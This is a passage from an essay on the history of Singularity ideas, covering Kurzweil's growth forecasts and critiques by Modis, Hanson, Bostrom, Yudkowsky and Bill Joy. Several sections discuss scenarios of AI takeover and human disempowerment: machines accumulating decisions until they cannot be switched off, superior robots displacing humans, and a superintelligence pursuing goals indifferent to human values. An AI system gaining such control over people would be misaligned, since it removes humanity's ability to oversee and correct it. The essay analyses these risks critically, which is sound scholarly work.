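4. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is exponential growth, in which knowledge doubles at regular intervals.

Kurzweil then supposes that the resources people devote to computing, N, also grow exponentially, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both N and V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

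The result is double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Kurzweil also considered equations such as dW/dt = W², whose solutions reach infinity at a finite date, but rejected them because matter and energy appear to be finite. So his Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Growth would stay finite, though it would look vertical to anyone who couldn't keep up with it.

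Much depends on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. If discoveries instead become harder as knowledge accumulates, so that dW/dt = c₂V/W, then substituting V = c₁W cancels the W's, and knowledge grows by the same amount every year. Kurzweil considered his own assumption conservative, because the gains from better circuits and better algorithms multiply. Deciding which assumption is right requires looking at what computers have actually done.

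By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the early 2000s. The figures since then look like simple exponential growth. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, up from the one year he reported in 2005. He calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when his 2005 book came out. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have multiplied it by about 262,000. In 2005 he also expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. His 2024 chart runs to 2023, and its scale stops at a tenth of that level.

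A gain of 11,200 times in under two decades is still very large, and far closer to Kurzweil's forecast than to steady yearly additions. But growth had slowed a little, when he had expected it to keep accelerating. In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations in about 2017, he also claimed less for the law, saying that it predicted the price, performance and capacity of information technologies, not of every technology.

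### Twenty thousand years of progress

In 2005 Kurzweil applied the law to progress in general. He measured progress in years at the rate of the year 2000, and said that the rate was doubling every decade. He therefore expected a hundred years of progress in the next 25 years and about 20,000 in the twenty-first century.

His figures fit a method that applies each decade's closing rate to every year in that decade. The first decade's closing rate is 2, so its ten years bring 20 years of progress. The second decade brings 40, and the next five years, at a rate of 8, bring another 40, for a total of 100 in 25 years. Ten decades bring 20,460 years of progress. The summary of a talk from the same year, *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), gives 10,000 years of change over the next ninety years, which also fits.

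If the rate rises smoothly instead, t years bring (10/ln 2)(2^(t/10) − 1) years of progress, and the totals are lower.

| Period | Kurzweil's figure | Each decade at its closing rate | Smooth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 25 years from 2000 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| 90 years from 2000 | 10,000 | 10,220 | 7,370 |
| 100 years from 2000 | 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,760 |

Kurzweil's method therefore overstates the century's progress by more than a third, although 14,760 years of progress would still be enough to transform human life. A more serious problem is that "a year of progress" has no clear meaning. CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post on a Princeton University technology policy blog, notes that doubling every ten years means growth of about 7% a year. At that rate, the decade from 1992 to 2002 brought as much progress as all of human history before it. Kurzweil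 could reply that progress used to accelerate more slowly, which would leave more of it in the past. Even so, it is hard to think of a definition of progress by which a decade that spread the web browser comes close to matching farming, writing, sewers and vaccines combined.

The historian Michael Bess makes a different objection. Kurzweil had written that the world would repeat the twentieth century's progress in fourteen years and then again in seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, finds that this quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. If each repetition took half as long as the last, the total time would never exceed 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028. The objection applies to Kurzweil's loose illustration but not to his law, which does not require the time to halve with each repetition. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly, the first three repetitions take about 12.5, 6.6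 and 4.5 years.

Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity will arrive in 2045. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, finds in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that this date comes largely from extrapolating computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society.

### The milestone charts and their critics

Kurzweil plotted important events on a chart to show that a single acceleration runs from the origin of life to the internet. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, from a gap of two billion years between the first life and the first cells to a gap of fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

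A list produces this line whenever its author names about as many events for each tenfold step back in time. If three events happened 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 900 and 90 years, so the pace seems to have risen tenfold. A woman writing her family's history might mention her great-grandparents' emigration, her parents' wedding, last year's new kitchen and this week's visit to the vet. The gaps shrink only because she remembers more about recent events and cares more about them.

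Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory. He combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This would be a good answer if the lists were independent. Combining them does less to correct the bias towards recent events, since they were all compiled at about the same time.

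The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected the lists for two articles of his own, did not think they were independent. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, explains that he supplied the dates for one list, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that the other twelve had heavily influenced both. One source was a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list came with dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

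The list without dates came from Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, who had also proposed two future milestones. In the first, human activity devastates other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear and evolution continues without them. Boyer's past milestones fit Kurzweil's line as well as anyone else's, so a person can accept the chart and still expect a disastrous outcome.

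Modis also doubted that any exponential trend can last. He argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which he wrote as X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t−t₀))), where M is the final ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth on this curve depends on both how much has already grown and how much room is left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while grass is plentiful and stop when it runs out. Early on, the S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) calculates that the two differ by 15% only when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling.

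Kurzweil accepted that exponential trends eventually flatten, but he placed the flattening after the Singularity. Until then, he said, new methods would replace exhausted ones, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, agreed that one S-curve can follow another but expected slow periods in between.

Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to find the ceiling in advance. In 2012 he wrote that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He expected much more growth later, once poorer countries had built the infrastructure, but by the early 2020s well over half of people outside the US and EU were already online. One growth curve had followed another with little pause, as Kurzweil would have predicted.

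In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, about twenty years after his first article on the subject, Modis checked whether the expected milestones had appeared. An exponential trend would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next at around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. What counts as a milestone is a matter of judgement, and someone else might include the smartphone or the neural networks behind modern AI. This makes both his test and the original charts weak.

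The case for acceleration is therefore strong for computing and much weaker for evolution as a whole. It also doesn't show whether the outcome will be good or bad, because a faster process can do harm faster.

### What "neither" could mean

Kurzweil may have meant that the outcome will be mixed. In his account of the fifth epoch, he writes that the Singularity will let people overcome age-old problems but will also amplify their ability to act on destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been written". The same techniques may help one biologist design a cure and another design a plague. On this reading, the future is neither utopian nor dystopian because it could go well or badly.

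Or Kurzweil may have meant that today's ideas of good and bad will stop applying. The rest of his sentence is about changing concepts, and Vinge had suggested something similar. But Kurzweil wrote "although", and he would have written "because" if the changing concepts were his reason for withholding a verdict. He also keeps using today's standards, which he couldn't do if they were about to stop applying. He calls human bodies frail and much human thought petty, looks forward to people living as long as they want, and predicts that civilisation will in many ways be a better example of what people now regard as human.

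A third possibility is that Kurzweil was classifying the Singularity, not judging it. The arrival of multicellular life was neither utopian nor dystopian, and if the Singularity is another stage of the same kind, perhaps the words don't fit it either. The chapter's title, "The Six Epochs", supports this reading, as does his statement that the Singularity will be the next step in evolution. But he describes the sixth epoch as one in which "dumb" matter turns into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and people who are only classifying don't usually use such words of praise. He also calls this the "ultimate destiny" of the universe, which is difficult to reconcile with an unwritten story. If people might destroy themselves first, the universe might never reach that destiny, particularly since he thinks humanity is probably alone in the universe.

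The text best supports the mixed reading, but that reading concerns what could happen, and Kurzweil leaves little doubt about what he thinks will happen. His article *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006) repeats his earlier definition of the Singularity almost word for word but omits the clause about utopia and dystopia. Instead, he predicts an end to illness as people know it, and to hunger, poverty and pollution. He expects constructive uses of the new technologies to outweigh destructive ones, as he believes they already do.

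The article drew several responses, including one from Richard Eckersley, an Australian researcher on well-being. He objected that this future had little to do with what makes people's lives go well, above all their relationships with each other. Kurzweil wrote a reply, and he had already argued in The Futurist that people romanticise the past. He pointed out that two centuries ago a woman in Sweden, then the country with the longest life expectancy, could expect to live to about 35, while a Japanese woman in 2006 could expect to live to almost 85. Longer lives don't answer Eckersley's objection, because he could welcome the sanitation and antibiotics that helped extend them and still doubt that a person with a thousand times the memory would have better friendships.

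Kurzweil also became firmer about what people should do. In 2006 he described three stages in thinking about new technology: wonder, then dread, then the realisation that the responsible path is to pursue the benefits while managing the dangers. When he described the stages to the Council on Foreign Relations, the last had become a "moral imperative to continue progress", because so much suffering remained. This is a respectable moral argument, but in making it he is no longer neutral. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also attributes to him the belief that the law of accelerating returns proves the Singularity inevitable. The moral argument fits awkwardly with that belief, because people don't need to be urged to do something they can't avoid.

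### Why the merger matters

Kurzweil can be calm about machines overtaking human intelligence because he doesn't see humans and machines as separate parties. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that intelligent machines were tools that extend human reach, like the first stick someone used to knock down fruit, and not an alien invasion from Mars. In 2005 he expected robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries, connect with neurons and link them to computers. He concluded that future machines would be human, even if they were not biological. If that is right, people can't lose their place to machines, because the machines will be what people have become.

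Kurzweil's reasons for calling the machines human are not very strong. In a 2006 article in *The Futurist*, he argues that nonbiological intelligence comes entirely from human civilisation and will draw partly on the design of the human brain. The first point is true of every machine people have built. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that humans are the species that seeks to extend its reach beyond current limits, a definition that would count any machine with the same ambition as human. He does not apply this definition consistently, since the 2006 article also says that people will become "more 'machine' than 'human'".

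A merger in the stricter sense, with machines inside human heads, does not depend on these definitions, but it may not last. Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part of a person's intelligence to double at least every year while the biological part stays the same. If the two start out equal, the brain would contribute about one part in a thousand after ten years and about one in a million after twenty. A person might then hardly notice damage to the brain but would lose nearly everything if the machine part were damaged. Moravec had foreseen this when he argued that a human mind among machines would have to exchange its parts until little of it was human. Kurzweil sees this as a person growing, but it could also be seen as a person being replaced over twenty years.

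People who refuse to merge are a harder case for him. He thinks machines will seem to them like devoted servants, but that serving them will take up only a trivial part of the new intelligence. In a dialogue at the end of the chapter, Molly, a character from 2004, voices their worries when she says she is afraid of becoming a pet. Kurzweil, also a character, assures her that biological life uses very little of the solar system's matter and energy, and that it will be preserved just as people today try to preserve the rainforest. Molly replies that this is just what she was afraid of.

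She would be disempowered, however kind her servants were. She would live on because superior minds had decided she was worth the trouble, and she could do nothing if they changed their minds. She could escape only by giving up the life she wanted to keep. So even if everything goes as Kurzweil expects, his claim that nobody gets taken over holds only for those who join.

### Whether the person who merges survives

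The claim holds for those who do join only if they are still the same people afterwards. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", someone who regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. In an essay that Kurzweil (2020) reprinted in *celebrating*, a web page for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he points out that the body constantly replaces its atoms and molecules. He compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water is always changing. He exaggerates when he says that all his matter is new within weeks, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but his argument requires only that much of his matter be replaced.

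Moravec had defended much the same view. Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil accepts that a copy made while he slept would not be him, and that destroying the original afterwards would be the end of him. He then argues that replacing him bit by bit would also be the end of him, because it too would leave a new version and no old one. But his body already replaces itself bit by bit, so he asks whether someone else is constantly taking his place. He leaves the question open.

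The weakest step is the one from copying to gradual replacement. If one town replaces its wooden bridge plank by plank while people keep crossing it, and another builds a copy of its bridge downstream and burns the original, both end up with a bridge of new wood. But most people would say only the first town has kept its old bridge. If survival depends on an unbroken process, gradual replacement could preserve a person even though copying does not. Kurzweil's merger would then be safer than uploading a scanned brain to a computer, provided it was slow enough and the person's mind kept working throughout.

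It's unclear whether anyone could tell if a person had survived merging with a machine. Kurzweil thinks only the conscious being itself can observe its consciousness, and that no instrument could detect it without relying on philosophical assumptions. He predicts that people will come to accept machines as conscious, but adds that this is a political and psychological forecast that science can't confirm. A woman who had merged with a machine would insist she was the same person as before, but so would a copy that had replaced her. If the original woman had died in the process, the outcome would be a catastrophe that other people would mistake for a success.

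### *The Singularity is Nearer* and the brain interface

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive around 2045. He says that humans are in the fourth epoch and that passing the Turing test will bring them to the fifth. He predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects this to multiply the power of their minds millions of times by 2045.

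Kurzweil writes about the risks more bluntly than in the opening chapter of the 2005 book. He says life in 2045 will be profoundly better if people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, but if they fail, "our very survival is in question". He mentions engineered pandemics, chain reactions of self-replicating machines, and job losses from automation, and he thinks there are promising ways to reduce the dangers.

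This is the mixed reading again, with a worse downside, but the book's emphasis is still hopeful. The chapter "Peril" takes up 20 pages, and "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better" takes up 84. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, criticises the book as too idealistic and says it neglects the ethical, social and existential dilemmas of such a large change. Her title uses the word Kurzweil declined in 2005. It suits the book's tone better than "neither" does, but it fits less well with his warning that everyone might die on the way, which a utopian would not normally give.

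Kurzweil had for years pointed to brain implants as the beginnings of a merger. His older examples were cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of sound, and implants for Parkinson's disease. In one of the essays on the anniversary page, he claims that the Parkinson's implant replaces the neurons the disease destroys. The implant relieves symptoms by sending electrical pulses to living neurons, but it doesn't take over the function of the dead ones.

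Brain-computer interfaces had improved a great deal by the mid-2020s. In January 2024 surgeons gave a paralysed man an implant from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded. The implant has 1,024 electrodes and lets him move a computer cursor by intending to move his hand. That year, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. A computer used signals from 256 implanted electrodes to turn the sentences he was trying to say into text, with about 97% of the words correct.

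The devices are wonderful for these men, but they carry instructions out of the brain, and the men still think with the same brains as before. By 2026 nobody had built anything like an extra neocortex in the cloud. In his appendix, Kurzweil puts the number of neurons in a brain at about 100 billion, or roughly 100 million for each of Neuralink's electrodes. If the number of electrodes doubled every year from 2024, there would be one for every neuron in about 2050. This gives an idea of how much engineering remains, but it doesn't refute a forecast for the 2030s, because a useful link might need far fewer electrodes, or none at all.

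The timing matters because Kurzweil expects machines to reach human level before people can connect their brains to them. Passing the Turing test would show that a machine can match human conversation, but it would not merge people with machines. Even Kurzweil's own schedule leaves some years between 2029 and the cloud-linked brain, and the gap will be longer if surgery and safety trials move more slowly than software. During that gap, people with ordinary brains would still be separate from machines that were already their equals or superiors.

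## Objections that the path could be bad and could be refused (1994–2016)

Kurzweil expected the merger with machines to give people longer lives and larger minds. The economist Robin Hanson had already described a less comfortable future, in which machine minds would together be richer than humanity but most would earn little more than their running costs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later asked whether competition could remove everything that makes a mind worth having. In 2000 the computer engineer Bill Joy, who had read Kurzweil's work before publication, argued that people should refuse to develop the most dangerous technologies.

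### Minds that copy themselves

Hanson teaches at George Mason University in Virginia and is known for conclusions that sound absurd. *Book Review* (2016), a Slate Star Codex blog post about his later work, quotes his colleague Bryan Caplan, who usually reacts to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that scientists would learn to copy a human brain into a computer before anyone could write a program as intelligent as a person. They would model small units such as synapses, then record the state and connections of every unit in one brain. They would not need to know how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding what it does. The copy, or "upload", would behave like the original person and could do the same work.

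A factory could copy an upload as fast as it could build the hardware, and the copy would need no childhood or training. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who doesn't mind either way whether there are more of her:

1. Someone offers to lend the money for a copy's brain and body.
2. The lawyer agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still find life worth living.
3. The copy starts work, and the extra competition lowers lawyers' wages a little.
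4. While wages remain above her minimum, she and her copies keep accepting loans.
5. The copying stops when wages reach that minimum.

If lawyers start at $200 an hour and one who is willing to copy herself would accept $4, the wage falls towards $4. Other lawyers can refuse to copy themselves, but this doesn't protect them, because copies of a few willing lawyers can fill the whole market. Hanson thought a large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of one woman.

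Uploads would meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They would differ in the lowest pay they would accept, those who accepted the least would leave the most copies, and the copies would inherit the originals' outlook almost perfectly. Lenders would speed up the process by seeking capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay.

Hanson expected attitudes to death to change too. An upload might make a copy for a venture that would probably fail, knowing the copy would lose its brain and body when the money ran out. Uploads who found this no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much would take more of these chances and become more common. Few would raise children, since copying a trained adult is cheaper. Unrestrained copying would fail in the long run because it would use up a lineage's wealth. Selection would favour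 whatever brought the lineage the best long-term return, and leisure would survive only as far as it contributed to that return.

Hanson did not think this was a disaster. Total wealth would rise, so an ordinary person who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. Someone whose only asset was her ability to work would be in trouble, so he advised people to diversify. He also argued that an upload who makes many poor copies of itself must prefer them to a single richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children.

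That argument relies heavily on consent. A person's belief that her life is worth living is usually good evidence that it is, but the evidence is weaker if investors chose her because she would believe it under almost any conditions. Hanson himself thought that someone would probably use drugs or even torture to change uploads' values if that worked, and that pirates might force millions of stolen copies to work as slaves.

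Hanson returned to the subject at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016). Its "ems" are whole-brain emulations, which he has also called "uploads". Most are copies of fewer than a thousand people, and they work most of the time for wages close to the cost of their hardware. But they are never hungry, cold or ill, and virtual surroundings cost so little compared with running a brain that even a poor em can live in a mansion. They also fall in love and tell jokes. Hanson thinks most of their lives would be worth living, and points out that nearly all of humanity's ancestors lived near subsistence too.

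The ems keep these human traits because their makers don't understand the brain well enough to take it apart. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once people could build competitive human-level AI or split off parts of minds. Events didn't follow the order he assumed, since by 2026 AI systems could draft contracts and nobody had uploaded a human brain. His reasoning about copies still applies to any software that can do a job, except that ordinary software has no minimum wage. It only has to earn the cost of its chips and electricity, whether or not it has anything to enjoy.

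### Colonists who cannot afford to stop

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes competition among space colonists. They send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. Colonists vary in what they value, and nobody makes them all follow the same plan.

If each colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, then each colony founds G = N/A new ones. Suppose a colony could launch 1,000 seeds and one in 500 would survive. G would be 2, so the number of colonies at the frontier would double every generation. But colonists who left earlier, with the resources for only 500 seeds, would still replace themselves and would get ahead of everyone else. The same is true whenever G is above 1, so the frontier eventually moves at the highest speed for which G equals 1, meaning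 that on average only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another.

The colonists who turn everything they have into speed and durability therefore win at the frontier, and a colony that paused to build concert halls would fall behind. Hanson calculated that a trillion plain seeds would be worth no more than a million that were twice as penetrating. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

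The model leaves vast resources unused wherever they can't support fast growth, so the image of a burned commons is a little misleading. Hanson thought this might explain why astronomers see so much starlight going to waste even if colonists passed this way long ago. He granted that the wasted starlight isn't puzzling if interstellar civilisations are extremely rare. He also noted that slower colonists with very different preferences might arrive later and use what the first wave had left. A first wave that cares only about speed therefore need not determine what happens to the rest of the universe.

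Property rights would change the result, but they would be hard to enforce. In a message to a mailing list in March 1998, Hanson explained that the frontier is already moving as fast as colonists can sustain, so the resources needed to catch someone who has slipped ahead grow roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions Hanson's assumption that colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations in which to work. Colonists who travelled very long distances in each hop would go through few generations, so the selection pressure on them might be different. Hanson (2008) wrote that what humanity's descendants are like will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

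### Competition against the things worth having

Bostrom, who was then at Oxford, put the general worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He was arguing against the comfortable view that because evolution has produced brains and consciousness, it will go on producing things people would recognise as progress. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans enjoy humour, love, art, sport and conversation because the capacities for them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, or came along with capacities that did.
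2. Conditions will change, and these activities may stop helping.
3. Some agents will go on spending resources on them for their own sake. Others will spend everything on growth.
4. If nothing restrains the second kind, they will grow faster and come to hold nearly all the resources.
5. Preventing this means changing which behaviour pays, and changing it for everyone, because any exempt group could outgrow the rest.
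6. Only a singleton could do that. A singleton is a single highest-level decision-maker that can settle a world's major coordination problems.

Bostrom described two ways the fourth step might turn out. In one, minds remain much like people but do only dreary, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. In the other, there may be no people left. An uploaded mind might hand its arithmetic to a specialised program, much as a firm replaces its own bookkeeper with an outside one, then hand over its planning, then its judgement of other people. Each exchange would make it more efficient. Eventually the economy might consist of modules that pass each other data through standard connections, and perhaps none of them would be conscious. Consciousness would have disappeared without anyone deciding to abolish it, because no customer paid extra for it.

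This assumes that a mind can do everything useful without being conscious, and nobody knows whether that is true. If consciousness is part of what makes planning or judgement work, competition would preserve it. Play and art might survive because, like a peacock's tail, they are displays that only a healthy and capable agent can keep up. Bostrom considered this possibility but doubted that it was safe to rely on, since digital agents might find more efficient ways to prove their quality, such as letting an auditor inspect them.

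A singleton could be a democratic world government rather than a dictator, or perhaps a set of rules so well enforced that no one could break them. It could leave most decisions to others, and might only tax agents that spend everything on growth and subsidise those that do not. But a singleton with bad aims would have no rival to stop it, so it could permanently impose the kind of future it was supposed to prevent.

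Ten years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels but with nobody to benefit from them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Judged by Kurzweil's charts, this society would be a success, because computing power would keep rising.

### Five per cent against six

A small difference in growth is enough for Bostrom's fourth step. Suppose agents with the traits people value make up 99% of a population and grow by 5% each generation. Stripped-down rivals make up the other 1% and grow by 6%. After n generations the ratio of rivals to valued agents is

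(1/99) × (1.06/1.05)ⁿ

The two groups are equal when this ratio is 1:

n = ln 99 / ln(1.06/1.05) ≈ 4.595 / 0.00948 ≈ 485

After 100 generations the rivals still make up only about 2.5% of the population, but after 970 they make up 99%. With human generations of 25 years, the groups become equal in size after about 12,000 years. Uploads that copied themselves once a month would reach that point in 40 years.

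The number of valued agents needn't fall. If resources are unlimited, by the halfway point they have lost most of their share of the world, but there are about 19 billion times as many of them as at the start. A person who cares about the number of good lives might be delighted. But if resources run out and the total population can no longer grow, while the ratio keeps changing in the same way, each additional rival means one fewer valued agent.

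The example assumes that traits are fixed. If, after 100 generations, the valued agents found a way to grow at 6% without giving up anything they cared about, the rivals' share would stay at 2.5%. Rivals could also change. If one in a thousand of their offspring reverted to the valued type each generation, the valued share would never fall below about 11%.

It also assumes that nobody coordinates. A tax that reduced the rivals' growth to 5% would hold them at 1% forever, and it would be easiest to introduce at the beginning, when they were few. But if one rival in a thousand escaped the tax, the escapees would start as one in a hundred thousand of the whole population and still equal everyone else combined after about 1,215 generations. This is why Bostrom wanted a singleton and not a treaty that most parties obeyed. The authorities could keep looking for escapees during that time, though,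 so control need not be perfect if it lasts and keeps correcting its mistakes.

Lastly, it assumes that the valued traits put their owners at a real disadvantage. Friends help each other through bad years, and a playful engineer may find a design that a diligent one misses. If such benefits reversed the growth rates, the rivals would fall from 1% to about 0.01% over the same 485 generations. Even traits that do slow growth might survive if their owners were patient. An agent who loved painting could put every spare hour into growth and paint when the competition was over, though this works only if the competition ends.

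The arithmetic is certain, but how much valued traits would reduce machines' growth rate is an empirical question. The reduction could be one percentage point, ten points or nothing. The example also leaves out how humans respond to the AI systems that are spreading, which researchers in the 2020s included in some models.

### Whether a greater mind would want better things

A future could be worthless even without competition. If one machine controlled everything, no rival could force it to give up art or consciousness, but it might never have cared about them.

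In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of value unless it was shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals, including the standards by which people revise them. He said he would be happy with a galaxy of strange, nonhuman beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he argued that goals without this inheritance would not produce such a galaxy and would probably produce something dull.

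Yudkowsky's best example is boredom. A mind with nearly all of human morality except the wish not to repeat itself might work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of having helped a friend but not care whether the friend existed. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them, though Yudkowsky admitted he wasn't sure this was possible.

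He did not claim that every omission would be fatal. A future without puns, for example, would be only a little poorer. The danger comes from combining an omission with enormous power. A man who never gets bored still has to eat, sleep and put up with other people's plans, but nothing would interrupt a mind that never gets bored and controls a galaxy.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers answered that competition would preserve boredom, because minds in a changing world have to keep learning. This is a fair point, and it suggests that selection could protect some values as well as destroy others. Yudkowsky anticipated it in his essay by distinguishing useful exploration from the human taste for novelty. A machine that explores only because it is useful will stop when it has found the best option available, whereas people often want a change even when the old thing was better.

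A more hopeful reply is that a mind much greater than a human one would notice that endless repetition is pointless and correct itself. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that this need not happen. Under his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The standard example is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would make it better at chemistry, law and persuasion, which would all help it make paperclips.

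Anyone who predicts that greater minds will converge on better values has to believe that some values really are better, that intelligent minds tend to discover which ones are, and that this discovery changes what they want. Someone can accept the first two claims and still doubt the third. A clever fraudster knows that her victims will suffer, and understanding them better lets her steal more. Arguments do sometimes persuade people to give up cruel practices, but usually by appealing to a concern for others that those people already had.

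Some convergence may happen for practical reasons. A machine that deals repeatedly with its equals has reason to keep promises, whatever its goals are. It has less reason to keep them to beings who can't retaliate, and after succession humans would be in that position.

The orthogonality thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to create. They might produce a machine that cares about people, by skill or by luck. But they would have to give it those values or a reliable way of acquiring them. Yudkowsky's warning, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes", rests on his view that no universal standard would correct the machine's values if they failed.

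### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, also feared that people would give up control to machines, but he thought they should consider stopping the technology's development. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long article for *Wired*, he traced his unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy thought it described a utopia and understated the dangers.

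One passage in it especially troubled Joy. It argues that people will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy learned on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. He was appalled to find merit in the reasoning, but he was right not to treat it as false because a murderer wrote it.

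Joy found support in Moravec's *Robot*, which compares humans with the marsupials of South America. Moravec wrote that when a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, and that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. The comparison is imperfect, because one southern marsupial, the opossum, spread north and now lives as far away as Canada. Moravec also expected taxes on robot companies, which would make the market less than completely free.

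Joy worried about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of molecules. All three could produce things that copy themselves, so one germ or robot could become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He thought these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction.

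He considered two alternatives to giving up these technologies. People might flee into space, but that would leave most of humanity behind, and the dangers might follow. They might build defences, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the whole planet, but this could malfunction and attack the life it was meant to protect. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

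The features that made these technologies frightening also made them difficult to ban. If a small group could build them in a garage, inspectors could not check only large facilities. Joy acknowledged the difficulty. He wrote that enforcement would need verification on an unprecedented scale, that people would lose some privacy, and that companies would have to show inspectors valuable secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it.

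Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up without waiting for anyone else, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended the ban to other countries. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The ban did not stop a determined government from cheating, but the American programme never came back and no country now openly keeps such weapons. Biological weapons were also fairly easy to give up, because germs are hard to aim and no company was making a fortune from them, whereas Joy called the new technologies phenomenally lucrative.

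His timing was partly wrong. He thought machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule were quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2026. So far, he has also been wrong that advanced machine intelligence would need no large facilities. The leading AI systems of the 2020s came from enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a project in someone's garage.

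### Replies to Joy

The essay provoked quick replies. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) first appeared on the website of the Extropians, enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits. It called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already considered these dangers deeply. Even if that accusation was true, it would not show that the dangers were small.

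Kurzweil's fullest answer is in chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*. He agreed with Joy about many of the dangers but distinguished giving up whole fields (broad relinquishment) from giving up particular dangerous applications (fine-grained relinquishment). He rejected broad relinquishment because it would deprive sick and poor people of enormous benefits and require a totalitarian government to enforce it. It would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it while responsible scientists lost the expertise to build defences.

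He would accept the fine-grained kind, such as an agreement among engineers not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He and Joy agreed more than their reputations suggest. In October 2005 they co-wrote an article in *The New York Times* objecting to the publication of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which they called a recipe for destruction.

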